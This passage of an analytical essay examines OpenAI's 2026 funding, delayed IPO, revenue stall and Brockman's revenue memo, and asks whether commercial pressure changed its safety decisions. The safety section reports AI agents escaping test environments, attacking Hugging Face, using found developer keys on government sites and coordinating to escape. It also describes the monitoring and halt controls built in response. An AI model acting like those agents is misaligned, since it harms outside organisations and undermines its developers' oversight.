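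By early November, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in the funding round, and it later gave investors more time. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest and that closing the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders. Borrowing instead is expensive because no major agency has given OpenAI a credit rating.

Many investors doubted that OpenAI had become worth $400 billion more in seven months, but even the reduced valuation was 47% higher than in March.

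### The IPO moves to 2027

When the March round closed, OpenAI was planning to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Law (2026), in *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*. That spring, Friar worried that OpenAI might miss its revenue targets while committed to such large spending, and she privately suggested waiting until 2027, according to reports cited by Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*.

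OpenAI went ahead with its IPO preparations. In mid-June it was preparing a confidential filing and aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It filed around the same time as Anthropic. A company that files confidentially sends a draft of its prospectus to the US regulator without publishing it, so it can correct the document or postpone the sale without showing its accounts to competitors. It must publish those accounts before it sells any shares. OpenAI has not yet published its accounts, so most of its figures still come from leaks.

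In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that OpenAI needed to deal with growing safety concerns as a private company. Several months earlier, Friar had given financial reasons for waiting, and OpenAI's results that autumn strengthened her argument. By December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

### Anthropic's listing as a yardstick

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It raised $81 billion in the offering, or nearly $120 billion including a private share sale at the same time. Until then, investors in OpenAI had no listed company with such similar products to compare it with. Now they could read Anthropic's detailed accounts in its prospectus and compare them with its market value.

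| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at listing | $1.25 trillion sought |
| Valuation divided by four times quarterly revenue | 22 | 31 |

OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 40% higher than Anthropic's relative to sales, although it was spending $2.35 to earn each dollar of sales and Anthropic was close to breaking even. At Anthropic's valuation of 22 times sales, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, little more than in March. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

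How OpenAI's valuation compares with Anthropic's depends on the accounting method. Anthropic's listing price was 18.5 times its annualized revenue, which reached about $81 billion in October. At the same multiple, OpenAI's reported $50 billion would make it worth about $925 billion. The $70 billion that OpenAI calculated by Anthropic's method in September would make it worth $1.3 trillion, slightly more than it was asking. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to show investors the higher revenue figure. It can also argue that its huge consumer audience justifies a premium, though most of those users bring in little money so far.

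A share price is also an unstable measure. Anthropic's bankers first expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, well above the valuation at the final offer price. At the start of December the Financial Times put Anthropic's market value at $1.4 trillion. Forlini wrote on 4 December that the shares stood 45% above the offer price, which would imply a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. Both figures can be right only if the share price rose by more than half in a few days. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved quickly, so a lasting recovery in Anthropic's shares would help OpenAI too.

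### The stall at $50 billion

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures, citing unnamed sources. The target would therefore have been about $62 billion.

The figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to the Journal's reporting as summarised by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. A drop in recent usage therefore lowers the projection for the whole year.

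Quarterly revenue can still grow after the run rate goes flat. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because its run rate was still climbing over the summer. That is close to the forecast of nearly $13 billion that The Information reported, and it would bring 2026 revenue to about $35 billion.

The forecast of $105 billion for 2027 is much more doubtful. If OpenAI started the year with annualized revenue of $50 billion, its monthly revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month to reach that total, and its annualized revenue would be around $175 billion by December. If growth began only in the summer, the monthly increases would have to be far larger.

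The Journal's sources partly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. The investor Matt Shumer called the model almost unusable for really complex tasks. Altman said on the day of its release that OpenAI still had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. According to figures cited by 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its September release.

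But GPT-6.2 came out only two weeks before the end of November, so it cannot explain why revenue was also flat in October. Competition is a better explanation. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, accounted for 33.4% of OpenRouter spending in its fourth week. On 13 October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. OpenRouter mostly reflects developers' choices, but the Journal's sources said spending by both consumers and businesses had grown less than expected.

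OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion figure in its public reply. A spokesperson said that enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing rapidly and that the company was finding new business in areas such as cybersecurity. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology".

### Brockman's memo and time-discounted revenue

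Brockman sent his memo on Thursday 3 December, the day the Journal published its report. He told staff that OpenAI would become a public company and face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". He said they should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and that most projects should aim for results in about six months.

His main measure, time-discounted revenue, uses a standard calculation from finance. If a project will bring in revenue R after t years, and the company discounts future income at a yearly rate r, the revenue is worth this much today:

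Present value = R ÷ (1 + r)^t

For a project that earns money over several years, the company discounts each year's revenue separately and adds the results.

Suppose OpenAI uses a discount rate of 30% a year and has to choose between two projects. A new feature for business customers would bring in $100 million in six months, and a more ambitious product would bring in $150 million in three years.

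- Business feature: $100 million ÷ 1.3^0.5 = about $88 million today
- Ambitious product: $150 million ÷ 1.3^3 = about $68 million today

The business feature is worth more, even though it brings in a third less money. This result depends on the discount rate, which OpenAI has not made public. If the rate were below about 17.6%, the ambitious product would be worth more. A high rate makes sense for a company whose products can lose their advantage within weeks of a rival's release, but it also makes almost any slow project look bad. For example, the $15 billion that OpenAI forecasts from devices and other new products in 2030 would be worth only about $5 billion at the end of 2026 at the rate used here.

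Brockman wrote that OpenAI would still make long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs. According to 凤凰网, he also said that its most sustained investment would be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier. He expected those models to be the most important foundation of revenue over the next two years, so he believes this long project will meet the new rule. Drug development is a clearer exception to the rule, because a new medicine usually takes many years to reach patients.

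In the memo, Brockman also wrote that OpenAI should accept pressure from future shareholders when it makes the company run its business better, and resist it when it gets in the way of the mission. He did not give staff a comparable number for measuring the mission.

Time-discounted revenue measures sales, not profit, which is an odd choice for a company that lost $13.5 billion in a quarter. A project that earns $100 million and uses $150 million of compute would score higher than one that earns $80 million and uses $20 million. Brockman partly dealt with this by writing that revenue depends on efficiency, since compute saved on one task can earn money on another. If managers have a fixed supply of chips, this gives them a reason to economise, because the $80 million project leaves far more chips for other work. The measure gives them no such reason if they can get more chips by raising more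 money.

User growth still matters, but only for the money it is likely to bring in. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still planned to increase its weekly users. Suppose a campaign attracts a million free users, and 2% of them start paying $20 a month a year later. Their first year of subscriptions would total $4.8 million, which is worth roughly $3.7 million today at a 30% annual discount rate. Under Brockman's rule, a team that could bring in $4 million from businesses next month would have priority for the same staff and chips.

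## Have commercial pressures changed OpenAI's research and safety decisions?

Commercial pressure has changed what OpenAI's researchers work on. In 2026 the company cancelled a video model because of its cost, broke up its science group and told staff to prefer projects that pay off within months. Most of the evidence suggests that this pressure has not weakened its safety decisions, at least since the summer. OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, and it held back a new model the day before its developer conference. But it took these steps after its agents had broken into another company's systems, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an incident than of how careful it was beforehand.

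### Research that lost its place

The clearest case of OpenAI changing its research for financial reasons is video, where it cancelled its next model after working out the cost. The researchers who stayed moved to simulations for robots. Those simulations are unlikely to earn much soon, so OpenAI did not move everyone to work that would make money quickly.

OpenAI for Science stopped being a separate group in April, when Codex and other teams took over its work. OpenAI said it was moving the work, not ending it. It has not said how many of the group's staff still work on science or how much compute they get. Science projects inside the Codex team probably have to compete for chips with features for paying programmers, without the head of a separate group to argue for them.

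The December memo, which asked that most projects aim for results in about six months, could affect far more research. Brockman's reason, Yildirim reports, was that "two years is an eternity in AI". The memo is days old, and no report has yet named a project stopped because of it. Safety research earns nothing directly, so its rank under the new measure depends on whether managers credit it for the releases it makes possible.

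### Who oversees safety

In March 2026, Altman handed supervision of the safety and security teams to colleagues, reportedly because he wanted more time to raise capital and secure data centres. This change does not show that the teams ran fewer tests or lost the power to stop a release, and OpenAI has not published their staffing or compute before and after the move.

Four months later, in July, OpenAI had its worst known security failure when agents it was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

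Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, described a more troubling case, in which OpenAI staff found models coordinating to escape and had to decide how quickly to resume work with them after a partial fix. The group says the agents then regained internet access and took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. If that account is right, OpenAI resumed too soon. But it does not show that a sales target or the March move caused the hurry, and the gaps in monitoring may be older than the reorganisation.

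### The two training pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs were still on hold, and it moved safety research to its more secure systems first.

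OpenAI was partly following its existing Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as its dangerous abilities grow. On 7 August the company decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

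Astra reached customers soon after the first pause. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*), 16 days after it disclosed the pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

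The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to restart the affected training run, giving up at least some of the compute it had already used.

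The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to collect Department of Education data that was already public.

Three days later OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh the benefit to customers against the risk of unauthorised actions. The delay is good evidence that safety staff could still affect a release six months after Altman gave up direct oversight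 of them.

### What a delay costs

OpenAI has said that its pauses set it back but has not quantified the effect. It wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman and Brockman.

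ChatGPT and the developer service kept running throughout the September pause, so OpenAI kept its existing sales, but it later lost revenue because its next model was delayed. If a new model would raise annualized revenue by $10 billion, roughly what OpenAI added between July and late September, each week of delay costs about $190 million in sales.

Delaying a model becomes expensive when a competitor releases something better in the meantime and customers leave. If the money only arrives later, the cost is fairly small. At the illustrative 30% discount rate used for Brockman's measure, $1 billion that arrives seven weeks late is still worth about $965 million. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 around 22 September, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra and in the middle of OpenAI's pause. Within about a week, OpenAI held back its own next model.

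The delay may have helped stall OpenAI's run rate that autumn, but no published figure separates its effect from those of stronger competition and GPT-6.2's poor reception.

Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). OpenAI's second pause, by comparison, lasted 11 days. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed safety standards that all developers would share. These would put a cautious company at less of a competitive disadvantage, but the proposal did not set the first threshold or the test a developer would have to pass.

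OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. The company said it would not bill customers for this continuing expense, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A shortage of chips may have given OpenAI a commercial reason to slow down, but it does not fully explain the decision. Pausing training can free some chips for customers. In the week before Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. However, a company that only wanted spare capacity would have had no reason to abandon a training run or delay a model that was close to release.

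OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. It was asking employers to give its agents access to company accounts, and an agent that breaks into websites is hard to sell to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman's view that the shift towards safety would be worth its drawbacks to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

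### New checks before release

By November OpenAI required a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. It also trained models without live internet access and had teams of its own models try to break out. A central control system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarised these rules and reported that OpenAI admitted demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

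Unlike the March move, these are changes in safety practice, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI. The monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which is not always an accurate guide to the model's goals, according to research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Some requirements are still plans. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working towards requiring a "safety case" before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The paper acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

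On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, had reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack the Department of Education's website. Choosing a critic makes the arrangement more credible, but its value will depend on what the assessors can publish.

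Legal pressure may have encouraged some of this safety work, so not all of it was necessarily a voluntary sacrifice of revenue. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked a court to require safeguards. OpenAI had also made commitments about safety decisions to state attorneys general when it restructured, according to Not For Private Gain.

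### Did safety delay the IPO?

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that it would be ill-advised to go public "given everything happening with safety". He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The main rival explanation for OpenAI staying private is that its finances were too weak, or the stock market too unsettled, for a successful listing.

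| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Friar privately suggests waiting until 2027 | Finances |
| June | The New York Times reports that OpenAI is leaning towards 2027 | Market |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Safety |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first training pause | Safety |
| 11 September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | Safety, by his account |
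| 20 September | The second pause begins | Safety |
| Early November | OpenAI has secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wants | Finances |
| End of November | Annualized revenue has been flat for two months | Finances |

The timing suggests that safety was not the original reason for the delay, since OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 IPO before the Hugging Face attack. According to the Times report that Ma relayed, OpenAI's main concern in June was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its IPO and then fallen quickly. Markets were still volatile in September.

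But the worst financial news came too late to explain Altman's statement. OpenAI's revenue was growing by nearly half in the quarter when he spoke, and the stalled funding round and flat sales came later. Executives might have foreseen these problems, but nothing published shows that they did. Judging by the dates, money and the market made a delay likely, and the events of the summer probably gave Altman another reason to confirm it. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether future catastrophes were easier to discuss than present concerns.

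Altman's argument that a private company can act more freely is plausible, and OpenAI's second pause, nine days after the interview, fits it. But Anthropic's experience weakens the argument, because Anthropic went public in November and announced by the end of that month that it was delaying its next model, even though no incident had forced it to. Its new shareholders had owned their shares for only days, so it is too early to know how much delay they will tolerate. OpenAI's structure also offers some protection because, according to Not For Private Gain, its nonprofit keeps control of safety decisions. If OpenAI went public, the pressure would come mainly from its share price and the money it still has to raise.

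Yildirim compared Altman's September remarks with the December memo and concluded that safety was not the company's key priority before the IPO. That conclusion goes further than the memo, which is about how staff should choose projects. No report of the memo mentions weakening a safety review. But the memo does give revenue more weight in daily decisions while OpenAI is still private, a period Altman said he wanted to keep free from that kind of pressure.

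### Researchers who object to the pace

In September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly, Garfinkle reported. According to Ma, he directed his accusations at both companies. Altman had already acknowledged, according to Axios, that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as their developers intended.

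One resignation from Anthropic does not show how many OpenAI staff share Coxon's view, or that managers overruled staff on a particular model. When OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company delayed it. Critics who think development itself is too fast may still be dissatisfied with slower releases, because OpenAI can keep training its next model while a release is delayed.

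If OpenAI considers a model too risky to sell, it could also keep it for internal use only. The model would still have some commercial value, since it could write code or speed up research. But OpenAI would have to pay for training without selling access, while competitors might sell something similar. Keeping the model inside the company would not make it safe either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

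## Do the changes show learning, imitation, lack of money or poor planning?

No single explanation fits all five of OpenAI's main decisions. A chip shortage explains why it closed Sora but not why it closed Atlas. Preparing for an IPO explains the revenue target of December 2026 but not the decision to keep working on a speaker. OpenAI's executives and their critics disagree about whether the company was choosing among experiments or reacting to its latest problem.

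### The executives' defence

Simo wrote on X on 19 March 2026 that every company goes through phases of exploring and refocusing. Friar made the same case a month later, telling O'Brien that growing technology companies naturally take on too much and that the great ones cut back in reasonable time, although doing so is "super painful". On this view, Sora and Atlas were part of the exploration through which OpenAI found out that Codex worked.

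If Simo and Friar are right, OpenAI should close products with weak results once it has had time to judge them, and keep those with strong results. Sora fits this pattern, since its user numbers had halved, and so does advertising, which grew quickly. Atlas is harder to judge because OpenAI never published its usage. The speaker has no results yet.

Brockman gave a different rule in his April interview with Big Technology. Alex Kantrowitz asked him why OpenAI could no longer work like Disney, which turns the same characters into films, theme parks and a streaming service. Brockman said that Sora's models belong to a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and that developing both with limited compute is very hard. OpenAI kept image generation, which is also a consumer product, because it runs on the GPT architecture.

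If OpenAI follows Brockman's rule when chips are short, it will drop products that need their own family of models and keep those that can share GPT. The speaker fits the rule because Brockman counts spoken conversation as part of the same technology as GPT. In July the technology writer M.G. Siegler argued that OpenAI's new voice model might make new devices "not just possible, but inevitable", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. But almost any software product can run on a language model, so the rule does little to help OpenAI decide which ones to refuse.

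Brockman also conceded part of the critics' case. He said that "the sum of random vectors is zero," meaning that efforts in different directions cancel each other out, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI's work in 2025.

### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

*No More Side Quests* (Jordamøn, 2026) described OpenAI as "reorganizing around its main rival's playbook". Anthropic already offered its chatbot, coding agent and office agent in one app when OpenAI announced its own superapp. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) likewise described the superapp as an answer to Claude Cowork.

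Jordamøn cites an Axios analysis, circulated inside OpenAI, which found that Anthropic received 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time and OpenAI about 27%. Those shares add up to 100%, so the analysis seems to leave out Google and every other supplier. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that March. O'Brien connects the surge in consumer interest with the Trump administration's punishment of Anthropic after a dispute over military use of AI, an episode OpenAI could hardly have copied.

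If OpenAI were imitating Anthropic, it would drop products Anthropic doesn't sell soon after falling behind, and keep coding and office agents. Sora and Atlas fit this prediction, but advertising and the home speaker contradict it. Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees and subscriptions, and it built its business on corporate customers and has no similar speaker.

OpenAI's interest in coding also predates the alarm of March 2026. Sacra notes that it bid $3 billion for the coding start-up Windsurf in the first half of 2025. Brockman said that around the middle of that year the company became serious about making its models work on messy, real-world code. OpenAI was therefore already competing with Anthropic in coding when it launched Sora and Atlas, and the change it made in 2026 was to adopt Anthropic's narrower range of products.

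### Did it run short of chips?

Jan-Erik Asplund of Sacra says OpenAI closed Sora to move chips from video to coding. Sherry agrees in *OpenAI Just Killed Sora, and It's All Anthropic's Fault*, and cites a video that OpenAI posted in December 2025. In it, Brockman said the company had taken computing power from its researchers so that ChatGPT users could generate images. "That was really sacrificing the future for the present," he said. He was speaking three months before the closure, so he was not making excuses for it.

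If OpenAI chose its cuts to save compute, it would drop the products that use the most compute per dollar earned, and drop them when a new model needed the capacity. Sora fits both predictions. OpenAI would keep advertising, which earns money from answers it would compute anyway, and would keep the speaker at least until people started using it. But closing Atlas probably freed few chips, since agents went on browsing from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also kept image generation, even though it had taken compute from researchers, so the company must have considered more than how many chips each product used.

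An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that OpenAI was losing consumers to Google and business customers to Anthropic, and had "little strategic choice" but to withdraw from businesses such as Sora. This overstates how constrained OpenAI was, since it still found money and staff for hardware.

### Was it getting ready for investors?

OpenAI went from moving video into ChatGPT to abandoning it within about two weeks. In *So Long, Sora*, Siegler attributes the reversal to alarm at Anthropic's progress and the push to go public. He argues that OpenAI could not justify the cost of video while trying to show Wall Street a path to profit. Axios adds the legal motive of entering an IPO with less exposure to copyright and safety claims.

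If preparation for a share sale explains the changes, OpenAI should remove losses and legal risks in the months beforehand and favour whatever brings in revenue soon. Advertising and the December target fit this explanation well. The speaker contradicts it, because it will have no sales before 2027 and has led to a lawsuit from Apple. A defender could reply that a device gives investors a reason to expect future growth, but the Disney partnership did too, and OpenAI gave that up.

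OpenAI was also planning to go public before it began to show restraint. In August 2025, during Simo's first week, its leaders were telling investors and partners that she was the steady leader the company needed. Her task was to turn "a chaotic, unprofitable startup" into a disciplined public company, according to techyes' *The power shift inside OpenAI*, apparently a copy of an article in The Verge. OpenAI released both Sora and Atlas within about two months of her arrival.

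Sixteen months later, Brockman used similar language in his December memo, telling staff to accept the pressures that go with "running a disciplined business", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). The approaching IPO seems to have made managers enforce a discipline they had long talked about.

### Did it start too much and plan too little?

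In February 2026, before the refocus, Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that OpenAI's approach for much of 2025 felt like "everything, all at once, yesterday". He thought some launches copied the outward form of successful platforms, such as an app store, without the conditions that had made those platforms work.

Evans attributed part of the problem to how AI labs are run. He argued that their heads of product do not control their own plans, because researchers discover something and the product staff then have to "turn that into a button". Simo had described the same process as a strength. In December, Landymore made a criticism similar to Evans's, contrasting OpenAI's "scattershot approach" with Anthropic's leaner operation.

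Poor planning should produce sudden closures, surprised partners and priorities that change every few months. Sora's closure fits well, since Disney's team learned of it half an hour after a joint meeting. OpenAI's top priority also changed from ChatGPT in December 2025 to coding and business users in March 2026 and revenue in December 2026. Atlas fits less well, because OpenAI had planned the merger for months and gave users a month's notice. The criticism is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can count every change of mind as evidence and could just as easily criticise a company that kept all its failures.

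In the same essay, Evans suggested a more calculating motive: that Altman knew OpenAI had no technology that others couldn't match, and was trying to exchange its highly valued shares for more durable positions "before the music stops". That fits the io purchase well, since OpenAI paid in shares.

He also explains advertising as a strategic choice. He cites OpenAI data showing that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Ads could pay for giving these users more powerful models, which might lead them to use ChatGPT more. If he is right, OpenAI had a reason to sell ads even while it was shifting its focus to business customers, because it needed to keep a large audience with little attachment to ChatGPT.

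### Ed Zitron's case that the business cannot pay

Ed Zitron doubts that any choice of products can save OpenAI. He runs a small public relations firm and writes a newsletter that had more than 80,000 subscribers when WIRED profiled him, according to an extract in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026).

His argument has two parts, and the first is about customers. He says people and start-ups have come to depend on AI tools sold below cost and will suffer when the suppliers try to save money, which he calls a "subprime AI crisis". He told O'Brien that the companies would then "start turning the screws". OpenAI's new shared usage allowance of November 2026 looks like an example, but OpenAI also cut prices for developers in July that year, which counts against his prediction.

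The second part concerns OpenAI's own bills. In July, Zitron, in *The OpenAI Bubble*, counted $748 billion that OpenAI had promised to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and at least $70 billion more to smaller suppliers. The total, at least $818 billion, is close to the roughly $880 billion of revenue that OpenAI's forecasts imply for 2026 to 2030. Some of the contracts may run past 2030, but the comparison supports his point that OpenAI can pay only if it grows enormously.

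Other parts of the essay are weaker. Zitron writes that OpenAI intends to "burn" over $852 billion by the end of 2030, about three times the $278 billion in OpenAI's July forecast. His figure is close to the company's planned spending on compute and infrastructure, so he seems to have left out the revenue that would pay for most of it.

He also imagines OpenAI collapsing in 2027. The company had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026 and expected to burn roughly $14 billion in the fourth quarter. Without new funding, it would run out in 2027 only if it burned about $86 billion that year, more than double the $40 billion it forecast.

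He was partly right about advertising. He cited an eMarketer projection that all AI chatbots together would earn $1 billion from ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure may prove close, and OpenAI will almost certainly miss its own target of $2.5 billion for that year. The 2030 figure already looks low, because OpenAI alone was earning ad revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season. He also thought Apple's lawsuit would almost certainly keep OpenAI from releasing a device for years, but the injunction Apple requested would not stop OpenAI from selling one.

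Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* gives a reason for caution about Zitron's forecasts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. His forecasting record is separate from his reporting, though, and the leaked 2025 accounts he published are among the best evidence about OpenAI's finances.

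If a lack of money caused the refocus, we would expect OpenAI to cut its most expensive and long-term projects first, as cash ran down, and keep only what brings in money quickly. This explanation fits December 2026 much better than March, when OpenAI was about to close a $122 billion funding round.

### Checking the explanations against five decisions

In the table, "yes" means the explanation would have led an observer to expect the decision, and "partly" means it fits the decision but does not account for important details.

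| Explanation | Held by | Sora closed | Atlas merged | Hardware kept | Advertising expanded | Revenue target adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by results | Simo, Friar | Yes | Partly | Too early | Yes | Partly |
| One family of models | Brockman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Imitation of Anthropic | Jordamøn, Heath | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Shortage of compute | Asplund, Sherry | Yes | No | Yes, so far | Yes | Partly |
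| IPO preparation | Siegler, Axios | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor planning | Evans, Landymore | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lack of money | Zitron | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every explanation accounts for Sora's closure, so that closure, though the most famous, is the least useful for choosing between them. The best test is hardware, which is expensive, late and far from earning money. Imitation, IPO preparation and a lack of money would all lead OpenAI to drop it.

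The device may have been less exposed to Simo's cuts than Sora or Atlas partly because Altman, the chief executive, had chosen to work on it himself. techyes reported that Simo's arrival freed him to concentrate on chips, brain-computer interfaces and consumer hardware. No leaked document confirms that his interest protected the device, but it would explain why he quickly denied the rumour in March that hardware would be cut next.

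Advertising is consistent with learning, lack of money and poor planning, but not with imitation of Anthropic. Ads need few extra chips, bring in money soon and help pay for the free service. They contradict the idea that OpenAI was leaving consumers for business customers, but Brockman denied that it was.

The December target supports the financial explanations most strongly, because Brockman mentioned the coming IPO in the memo. It also weakens the executives' defence that OpenAI alternates between exploring and refocusing, because a rule that most projects should aim for results in about six months makes it harder to return to exploring.

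### Apple in 1997 and Google in 2011

Apple lost about $1 billion in 1997, the year Steve Jobs returned to the company. He cut most of its products, including the Newton handheld computer, and planned four main computers: a desktop and a portable for consumers, and the same for professionals. Apple was profitable again the next year.

Friar's account of great companies "winnowing down" resembles this story, but Apple had far less money than OpenAI. Apple's cuts also removed a large part of its costs, whereas closing Sora barely changed OpenAI's. Jobs mostly closed other people's projects, while Altman closed products he had launched months earlier. Evans opens his essay with Jobs's 1997 remark that a company has to start with the customer and work back to the technology. OpenAI's research-led method starts with the technology and works towards the customer.

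Google is a closer match in one respect, because it too was growing fast when it made its cuts. After Larry Page became chief executive in April 2011, it closed or merged more than 30 products in about a year, including Google Labs, its site for experiments. But Google made nearly $10 billion in profit in 2011 and could afford to run small services. It made the cuts mainly so its engineers could focus on fewer products, while OpenAI also needed to free up chips.

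Google's cuts also show that a company can focus on the wrong thing. While closing small products, Google put great effort into Google+, a social network meant to compete with Facebook, then shut the consumer version in 2019. OpenAI's turn towards coding carries a similar risk if it was mainly a response to Anthropic, although Codex already has paying customers.

### How far the evidence goes

Much of the evidence about motives comes from leaked memos and anonymous sources. People leak for their own reasons, and a memo records what a leader wanted staff to hear, which may not be the real reason for the decision. Public interviews have the same weakness, since Friar and Brockman were defending choices they had helped to make. No published record shows executives comparing Sora with the speaker and choosing between them.

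Five cases are also very few. A worthless explanation with an even chance of matching each decision would still match at least three of the five half the time. The decisions are not independent, because the same few people made them under the same pressures. Choosing different cases would also change the scores. OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN in April would count in favour of poor planning, and its decision to shelve erotica would count against a shortage of chips.

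Most of these explanations were also written after the outcome was known, when it is easy to find signs that Sora was bound to fail. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app* (2026), one of the newsletter's writers predicted in December 2025 that the Disney agreement would help make Sora the leading AI video app. His co-author disagreed only because he expected Meta's rival app to do better.
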